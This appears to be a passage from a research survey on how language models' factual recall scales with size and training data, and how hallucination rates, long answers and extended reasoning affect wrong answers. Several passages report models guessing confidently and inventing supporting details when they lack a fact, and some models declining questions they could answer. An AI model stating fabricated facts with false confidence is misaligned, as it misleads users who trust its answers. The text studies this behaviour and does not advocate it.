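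For the Pythia models, the measured exponent α was about 0.083. On this theory, a model that doubled the number of quanta it had learned would reduce its excess loss by less than 6%, and halving that loss would require about 4,200 times as many quanta. A small improvement in loss late in training could therefore mean that the model had learned a very large number of rare facts. But a fact that appears fewer than τ times in the data stays unlearned however large the model is. Facts that never appear can't be learned at any τ, though their share shrinks as the data grow.

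The evidence from real language models is much weaker than the evidence from the artificial problem. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model seemed to predict them, and compared the sizes of the groups. The theory implied that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. In *Predictable Confabulations*, which is mainly about a direct law for factual recall, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found an exponent of 1.23 for how often scholarly topics occur. They called the agreement with 1.24 strikingly close, but given the uncertainty in that measurement, it could easily be a coincidence.

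The theory also seems to underestimate how much more data helps. If the exponent for parameters is 0.076, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the exponent for data should be about 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Michaud and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that larger models learn more from each example, so τ may not be fixed. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than in a single jump. Even if that assumption is wrong, models could still learn common things before rare ones.

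### Procedures and facts

The same reasoning suggests why a model's general ability could rise much faster than its stock of facts. There are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another, but a model can learn a single procedure that gives every answer instead of memorising them all. Every sum in the training text helps it learn that procedure. Knowing Rosa Lindqvist's birthday helps a model answer few questions other than when she was born, and only text about her helps the model learn it. Procedures are therefore far above most individual facts in the ranking by frequency of use.

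Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training methods can fit procedures into fewer parameters but can't do the same for arbitrary facts. Storing the year an organisation was founded takes about 9 bits if a model can infer only that it was within the last 500 years. Li cites an earlier finding that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this held for facts, accuracy on Li's obscure questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. The estimated rise across 100 openly available models was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

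If that is right, a new small model can match an old large one at reasoning and still store far fewer obscure facts. But Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may have biased the test towards knowledge that depends on size. Li also notes that heavily safety-tuned models decline some questions they could have answered, so if newer models decline more often, the test would underestimate how many facts they store.

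### Forecasting test scores

Developers would rather forecast test scores than loss. They usually predict a large model's loss from small models, then convert that loss into a score using a curve fitted to the small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second step using published results on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, were too noisy to predict, or showed no trend.

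Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4 text, but lower when it was measured on computer code. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes other failures, including models with identical pretraining loss that differ substantially on tasks, and translation systems whose loss keeps falling while their translations get worse. The relationship between loss and capability seems to be much steadier when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss then tracks capability even across changes of architecture. That helps a developer scaling up one training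 recipe, but not someone comparing models from different companies.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss, arguing that a two-step forecast compounds the errors of both steps, and predict accuracy Q directly from the computation C used in training:

−log Q = A / C^α

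Here A and α are new constants, fitted separately for each test. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points over 12 tests and 2.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

These results are largely compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues used popular tests, a consistent training recipe and a fairly short extrapolation. They also excluded from the fit any model that scored within five points of chance, which is where sudden jumps tend to begin. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to recover some information from that region by giving small models hints, so that their scores rise above zero and show a trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a second network to forecast scores from the losses on individual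 tokens, because averaging those losses may discard information needed for the forecast.

In the direct formula, accuracy also approaches 100% as computation grows without limit, which is a large assumption for a test of facts. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling, meant for tests with mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Facts missing from the training data would also impose a ceiling, but six or seven times as much computation is probably not enough to show where it is.

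Even a scaling law that predicted accuracy perfectly would not predict the error rate, because it would not show how often a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer false answers than Gemini 3 Pro at almost the same accuracy, and such a law would have missed that improvement.

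## How recall of facts grows with model size and training data

Larger models can store more facts, and models of any size are more likely to recall facts that appear often in their training text. Researchers have measured these effects with real facts and with invented ones, whose number and frequency they can control. The results help explain why newer, larger models answer more factual questions correctly. The results also suggest that newer models are hardly better at recalling facts than older models of the same size, even though they are much better at reasoning.

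### Bits per parameter

Nobody knows how much knowledge a collection of web pages contains, so it is hard to tell what share of it a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. Their software picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists, then wrote biographies from varied sentence templates. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, so the facts about one person contain

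log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but that followed from the employer and added nothing.

A model that knows only the lists has a loss of 47.6 bits on the facts about a person, and one that knows all the facts has a loss of zero. The reduction in loss is the information the model has stored. Names add a little more, because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. For N people and P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

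R = (N / P) · [(log₂ 160,000,000 − ℓ₁) + (47.6 − ℓ₂)]

Here ℓ₁ is the average loss on a name and ℓ₂ is the average loss on the facts about a person, both in bits. The formula excludes phrases such as "was born on", which contain no knowledge even when the model predicts them well.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people, presenting each person's facts 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly everything. The shape of the network made little difference. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training also had almost no effect, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge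 than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

In practice, few facts are learned under such favourable conditions. When the models saw each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, though for facts seen 1,000 times it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

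The wording also has to vary for a model to be able to use the facts it stores. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, models that saw each biography in a single fixed form could reproduce it word for word but answer almost no questions about it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much more compactly they could encode the sequences with the trained model's help. As they increased the amount of data, the total stored rose and then levelled off at that capacity. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

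The two estimates measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, but their models also had to learn the language of the biographies, which may explain part of the difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to data with random labels and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter. There is probably no universal constant, so 2 bits per parameter is best treated as a rough guide.

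Even at the higher estimate, a model can store far less data than its training text takes up. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of the text. Much of the text is repetitive or predictable, so this comparison exaggerates the shortage, but a model of this size clearly can't store everything.

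Having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that a model learns a fact. The billion birthdays imagined in the previous section contain 8.5 billion bits, not counting the names, and would fit into about 4.25 billion parameters at 2 bits each. But each of those birthdays appeared only once, and Allen-Zhu and Li needed to show a model each fact 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per parameter.

### How often the text states a fact

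Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied how repetition in training data affects recall of real facts. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

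These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 sampled questions, and only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to repetition. To test this, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many matching documents, so repetition was at least part of the cause. The model did badly both times on questions with few matching documents.

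Accuracy on rare facts also rose with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to do well on such questions, thousands of times more than any model they tested had. The estimate assumes that the training text stays the same. They doubted that more text would help much, because five separately collected datasets covered the facts in similar proportions.

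Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, made a less daunting estimate. According to Li, they found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size, and that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Some models are now that large, but a model trained on the web doesn't get 100 passes through Wikidata, and it has much else to learn.

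To recall a fact, a model needs training text that repeats the fact itself, and even a famous subject may not have enough of it. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them may give the year it opened. Li asked models for the names and founding years of universities, bridges, museums and similar things. For the most prominent ones, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. For the most obscure, they gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26%.

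Models can also fail to recognise researchers who are well known among specialists. Li asked models about computer scientists, and every model he counted recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations and is associated with the widely used program FlashAttention, but only 18% recognised Dan Suciu, who has about 24,000. Citation counts and a related index explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Li's explanation is that tutorials, documentation and blog posts repeat the names of people behind popular tools, but he didn't measure how often those names appear in the training text.

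### A formula for size and topic

Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models, some of them variants of one another, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The models produced 8,913 references. OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, listed 8.5 million publications on the broadest health topic but only 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

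The program SourceVerify searched several databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with the records it found. Matching details raised the reference's score, and contradictions lowered it. A language model then scored the reference's relevance to the topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers checked 288 references and found no fabricated one that SourceVerify had certified as real. It had failed to confirm 17 references to real papers, but the models that wrote those references had got at least one detail wrong in each. Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the published figures for the human review exclude his ratings.

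The main fit used 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came from four families. The result was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at one half. The formula gives these predictions:

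| Parameters | 100 publications | 10,000 publications | 1 million publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Multiplying a model's parameters by ten improves quality as much as multiplying the number of publications on a topic by about 1,650. The number of publications is only a proxy for how often the training text states a fact, so this comparison doesn't show that repetition matters little. A topic with ten times as many publications mostly has more papers to remember, and each paper may appear no more often in the training text.

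The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic adds 18 percentage points. Within single families, Smith and colleagues report that size explains 74% to 94%, but those fits use only three to six models each, and a line often fits three points well. Because the 60% includes variation between topics, a closer comparison for the family figures is the 79% of variation in average quality that size explains across all 16 models. Something other than size also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.05.

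The smallest models often reused the same pattern for a reference and changed only some details. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and Smith appeared under all 24 topics. Larger models made fewer errors of this kind. The program fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and 72% of those from Llama 3.1 405B. Many of the rest were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year.

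Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the largest Llama. This is better evidence for the role of frequency than the comparison between topics, because it doesn't depend on how many publications a topic has. It is still only a correlation, and the researchers had no access to the models' training text.

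Progress on obscure topics is slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the fit. Comparing the two topics is somewhat unfair, because a model can answer the climate change question by naming ten famous papers out of more than a million. There are only 32 publications on rural school dropout, so ten correct references would be almost a third of the literature.

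The prompt also didn't allow models to abstain, because it asked for ten references and told them to provide only the list, without commentary, questions or explanations. A model that could recall only four papers would have had to invent six more to comply. GPT-5 Nano refused once, on biometric voter registration, but the study can't show how often the others would have abstained if the prompt had allowed it.

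### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues motivate their formula with superposition, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in an n-dimensional space and can represent more concepts than there are dimensions. When it does, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so recalling one concept also picks up traces of others. The typical overlap between two random directions, about 1/√n, serves as a measure of this noise.

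A fact that occurs more often in training should have a stronger signal. If it occurs with frequency f and its signal grows as f^b, the model recalls it when

f^b > 1 / √n,

ignoring constants. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise, so it can recall rarer facts. With b equal to 1, a hundredfold increase in n would bring facts one-tenth as frequent within reach. If n also grows as a power of the number of parameters and the frequencies of facts follow a power law, the share of facts recalled grows as a power of both size and topic frequency. Taking logarithms gives the sum inside the sigmoid.

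The paper presents this explanation as an inspiration for the formula, not a derivation. The assumed power laws could not be tested separately, and the sigmoid was chosen because it keeps quality between 0 and 1. The noise in a real model also depends on how many other concepts are active at once, which 1/√n leaves out. The citation result also fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, because that theory too implies that larger models recall less-cited papers. If the paper's explanation is wrong, the formula could still be useful for forecasting, but there would be less reason to trust it beyond the range of the data.

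### Li's knowledge probes

Smith and colleagues tested only scholarly references. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes cover a wider range, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest are mostly general-knowledge questions that GPT-5 wrote. The harder ones come largely from Wikidata and records of computer scientists. To sort the questions, Li tried them on six models of increasing ability, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

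Li found that across 93 openly available models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910), much more than in the study by Smith and colleagues. But Li averaged each model's accuracy over all the questions, which removes most of the variation between topics.

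Letting a model reason before answering made little difference, raising accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning. It helped most on moderately difficult questions and not at all on the hardest. Reasoning may help a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one that is missing.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide many of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. Among 41 such models, Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used for each token explained 41%. This agrees with the experiments on invented people, in which a model with 32 experts used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times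 less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Developers can apparently use this design to increase how many facts a model can store without adding much computation to each answer.

Li's percentages probably overstate the advantage of counting total parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a replication of the first version of Li's study, two researchers writing as Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of these models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters at a time. A measure with so narrow a range tends to explain little. When Li predicted model sizes from accuracy, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for those in use, a much smaller gap than the one between his percentages.

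### Facts and the densing law

Xiao and colleagues (2024) called the rapid growth in capability per parameter the "densing law". They defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the number it actually has. Across 29 openly available models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

Li's finding that recall at a fixed size barely rises is evidence that the densing law does not extend to obscure facts. He made the same comparison for several standard tests, using scores that developers had published:

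| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.09 |

A company that replaces one model with a newer one of the same size could therefore get much better reasoning but about the same recall of obscure facts. Its staff might reasonably but mistakenly take the better reasoning as a sign that they can also trust the model on facts.

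Li found no significant gain, but this doesn't show that there was none. His 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.04 points a month to a gain of 0.33. At the top of that range, a new model would recall as much as a year-old model almost twice its size. The densing law implies that the older model would be about 12 times as large, so the results still exclude the law by a wide margin for these questions.

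The choice of questions matters more, because Li's filtering may have favoured facts whose recall depends on model size. Removing the reference models from the calculation, as Sturb and LawrenceC did, doesn't undo that selection. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li had no part in writing its questions. It also shows almost no gain over time, but that result comes from only ten models.

Refusals could also hide an improvement in recall. On the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall accuracy was more than 20 points lower. A difference in stored facts probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the trend across open models stayed near zero whether or not wrong answers lost points, which makes refusals a less likely explanation. Still, neither scoring method credits a model for a fact it has stored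 but declines to state.

Li, the study's only author, later wrote that his software agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the paper before he posted it. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name. They also found that Li's code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it hadn't. This made small models look better than they were.

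These corrections undermined Li's headline estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. He had made the estimates by using his formula in reverse, and had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion after their corrections, and they don't trust that number either. Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper, removing 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. He now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method is too sensitive to scoring to be much use for estimating the size of a particular model.

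The result on recall over time is much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC recalculated it with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning variants, and with both ways of treating negative scores. Each time, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, well below what the densing law would predict. They were looking for faults and used Li's own data, so their agreement with Li rules out many calculation errors, but it doesn't show whether a different set of obscure facts would give the same result.

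### Recall and willingness to answer

Both studies measure recall, but not how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it can't recall the right one. Li's revised scoring gives zero for both false answers and refusals, so a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly scores the same whether it invents answers to the other 40% or declines them all. In the study by Smith and colleagues, a model could avoid false references only by not following the prompt.

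Neither formula can therefore predict an error rate. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Li's questions and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%, so GPT-5.5 appears to recall more facts. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 also gave more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.7, but almost twice as many wrong ones.

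## Why models that know more still give wrong answers

A model's error rate depends on how much it knows and how often it answers anyway when it doesn't know. Larger models usually have higher accuracy, which leaves fewer questions on which they can go wrong. But if their hallucination rate also rises, they can make more false statements despite knowing more. GPT-5.5 answered far more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly than Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it also made more false statements because its hallucination rate was 86%. It would have needed a rate below about 51% to make fewer.

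### From avoidance to wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and the openly available BLOOM model families. They asked each model thousands of questions and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (Euronews, 2024). The questions covered arithmetic, anagrams, geography and science, and the GPT models ranged from an early GPT-3 to GPT-4 (Engadget, *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*).

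Newer and larger models gave more correct answers. But they also avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a growing share of the responses that weren't accurate, according to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 40. If its successor gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and avoids five, it knows more but gives 75% more wrong answers.

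GPT-4 was much larger than the early GPT-3 models and had far more post-training, so the finding doesn't show that size alone was responsible. The older models' avoidance wasn't always caution either, since the category included changing the subject, which a weak model may do without any sign that it lacks the answer. Users are still better off with an irrelevant reply than with a false one they believe. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that people who judged the answers made mistakes on 10% of easy questions and 40% of difficult ones, often by accepting false answers as true.

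Newer models don't follow a single trend. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, but xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 17%. On the newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, against 11% for the slightly less accurate Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers can evidently build highly accurate models that often abstain, but some of the most accurate models still guess on most questions they can't answer.

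### Hallucination rate and model size

Artificial Analysis plots accuracy and hallucination rate separately against the number of parameters for openly available models. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, illustrates why the two are kept separate. It has only 1 billion parameters, yet its hallucination rate is 1%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that the model's index was −1 because it declined the vast majority of the questions. These two figures imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

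Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89, which means that at least 89% of its answers were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B's predecessor, which had 1.3 billion parameters, scored −85, so it got at least 85% of the questions wrong and no more than 7.5% right. OpenBMB therefore reduced the error rate to about 1% between two models of similar size, neither of which answered many questions correctly.

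A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenBMB's larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 22%, which implies that it answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly. It therefore gave more than twice as many false answers as true ones. A model that could make the distinction would have declined most of that 20% as well.

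### False claims in long answers

The reliability of claims can change over the course of a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies for the FActScore test, answered open-ended prompts on 401 topics for LongFact++, and described people and things from real chatbot conversations for WildHallucinations. Claude then split the answers into claims and looked for evidence for each.

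Chakrabarti fitted the chance p that a claim is false to its position t, which runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β · t + u

Here u allows for some answers being worse than others throughout, and β measures how quickly claims get worse within an answer. These are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++:

| Parameters | False at start | Relative rise | False at end | Rise in points | β |
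|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | ≈72% | ≈9 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | ≈57% | ≈19 | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | ≈49% | ≈23 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | ≈42% | ≈20 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | ≈34% | ≈15 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | ≈28% | ≈17 | 1.14 |

*Values marked ≈ follow by arithmetic from the unrounded published figures.*

In this table, bigger language models are more reliable in the ordinary sense of the word, although Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the claim that they are less reliable. The largest model has the lowest share of false claims at both the beginning and the end of the answer, and its share at the end is lower than the two smallest models' shares at the beginning. Across all three tests, the next larger model in a family had a higher overall share of supported claims in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the two exceptions,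 Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B on FActScore and WildHallucinations.

The relative rise grows with model size, partly because larger models start with a smaller share of false claims. On the biographies, 90% of the first claims from Qwen3-1.7B were false. That share could rise by only 11% in relative terms before every claim was false, and it rose by 6%. Qwen3-32B started at 14% and rose by 230%. The paper's headline figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from comparing these two models.

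The rise in percentage points and β are less sensitive to this problem. On LongFact++, both are much higher for the 4-billion-parameter model than for the smallest one, but neither shows a clear trend above that size. Larger models get worse as they write, but there is little evidence here that the effect keeps growing with model size.

The results on WildHallucinations are less favourable to large models. By the end of an answer, about 85% of the claims from Qwen3-32B lacked support, compared with about 82% for Qwen3-4B. But Claude could check claims only against a fixed set of up to ten web pages for each subject. A true but obscure detail missing from those pages would count as unsupported, which might penalise models that know more such details.

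### How one false claim leads to the next

The text a model has already written is part of the input for its next prediction. Suppose it writes, wrongly, that Rosa Lindqvist studied at Uppsala. If it then names her doctoral supervisor, the most probable name will be someone at Uppsala. It may add a thesis title and a graduation year to match, and all three details will then fit the earlier text but rest on a false claim.

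Chakrabarti measured this by comparing claims that followed a true claim with claims that followed a false one. A model that knows nothing about a topic will make many false claims in a row even if none of them causes the next, so Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both true and false claims. For Qwen3-8B, 29% of claims were false after a true claim and 50% after a false one, a ratio of 1.71. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 74% and 80%, a ratio of 1.08. As with position, the ratio grows with model size partly because larger models make fewer false claims after a true one. The difference between the two rates was about 20 percentage points for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

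If each claim depended only on the one before it, the share of false claims f in a long answer from Qwen3-8B would settle where

f = 0.29 · (1 − f) + 0.50 · f,

which gives about 37%. Without compounding it would stay at 29%. Starting from a true claim, such a chain gets very close to 37% within three claims. Chakrabarti found instead that the share rose fairly steadily through the whole answer, so the link between neighbouring claims can't be the full explanation. Errors may accumulate over longer distances. Another possibility is that answers tend to start with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. A biography usually gives someone's profession before the name of their school.

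An intervention gave more direct evidence of cause and effect. At each step, Chakrabarti compared the model's probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family:

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the smaller model gave to token x, and q(x) is the probability the larger model gave it. At steps where the two models diverged strongly, the intervention reduced the spread of δ without changing its average, which made tokens less likely if the gap between the models was unusually far from the average. Across six models, false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Applying the intervention only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed.

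The second result suggests that what happens just after an error helps to cause the next one. The size of this effect is hard to tell, because the larger model's probabilities also reflect its knowledge, and keeping the average fixed doesn't remove all of that influence. Chakrabarti calls the result an upper limit on what a method without the larger model could achieve. The study also relied on labels from Claude that no human checked, and it didn't test any model in its reasoning mode.

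### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers let users control how long this takes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without search. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

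The error rate often rose at the higher setting. On SimpleQA, it went up by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one case, it gave the wrong date for a computer scientist's honour, moving from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" and inventing supporting details along the way.

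Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They found that wrong final answers from gpt-oss-20b first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks because reasoning at high effort was over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answers could still have appeared after more reasoning than at low effort.

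Extra computation can also reduce errors. With more reasoning, Grok-3 mini's error rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, and 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions. Zhao and colleagues also had models answer each question 15 times and used the most common answer. This cut GPT-5 mini's error rate by 8 points, again mostly through abstention. Whether errors rose or fell, the main change was in how willing the model was to answer.

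Some reasoning can still be much better than none:

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 44% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 15% → 65% | 10% → 15% | 75% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 58% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 19% → 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8% → 17% | 64% → 37% | 27% → 46% |

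*The first figure is with little or no reasoning and the second is with reasoning on. The last column follows by subtraction.*

FRAMES contains questions that require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. A model may know that Picasso died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out in 1973, but have no stored link between the two. Once the model has written the year, it becomes part of the input and makes the album easier to find. Reasoning helps here because each step affects the next, which is also why a false claim can do harm in a long answer.

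GPT-5 also doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA, a much larger gain than the 2.3-point average Li found on his obscure questions. GPT-5 had apparently stored many of these facts but couldn't retrieve them without some reasoning. Qwen3-8B made no such gain, probably because it hadn't stored them.

### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers that nobody could infer from anything else, and let I be the number of bits of information that the trained model holds about the right one. The model's reasoning draws only on its parameters and the question, so it can't increase I. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

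P(no correct answer) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%, however long the model reasons. With 3 bits of information, the minimum falls to 53%. The bound is quite loose, since a blind guess at a birthday fails 99.7% of the time. It also counts an abstention as a failure, so it limits accuracy but doesn't determine whether the model will guess.

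More reasoning helps when the model can get new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its error rate from 17% to 8%. Without search, almost 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

### Facts a model knows but doesn't use

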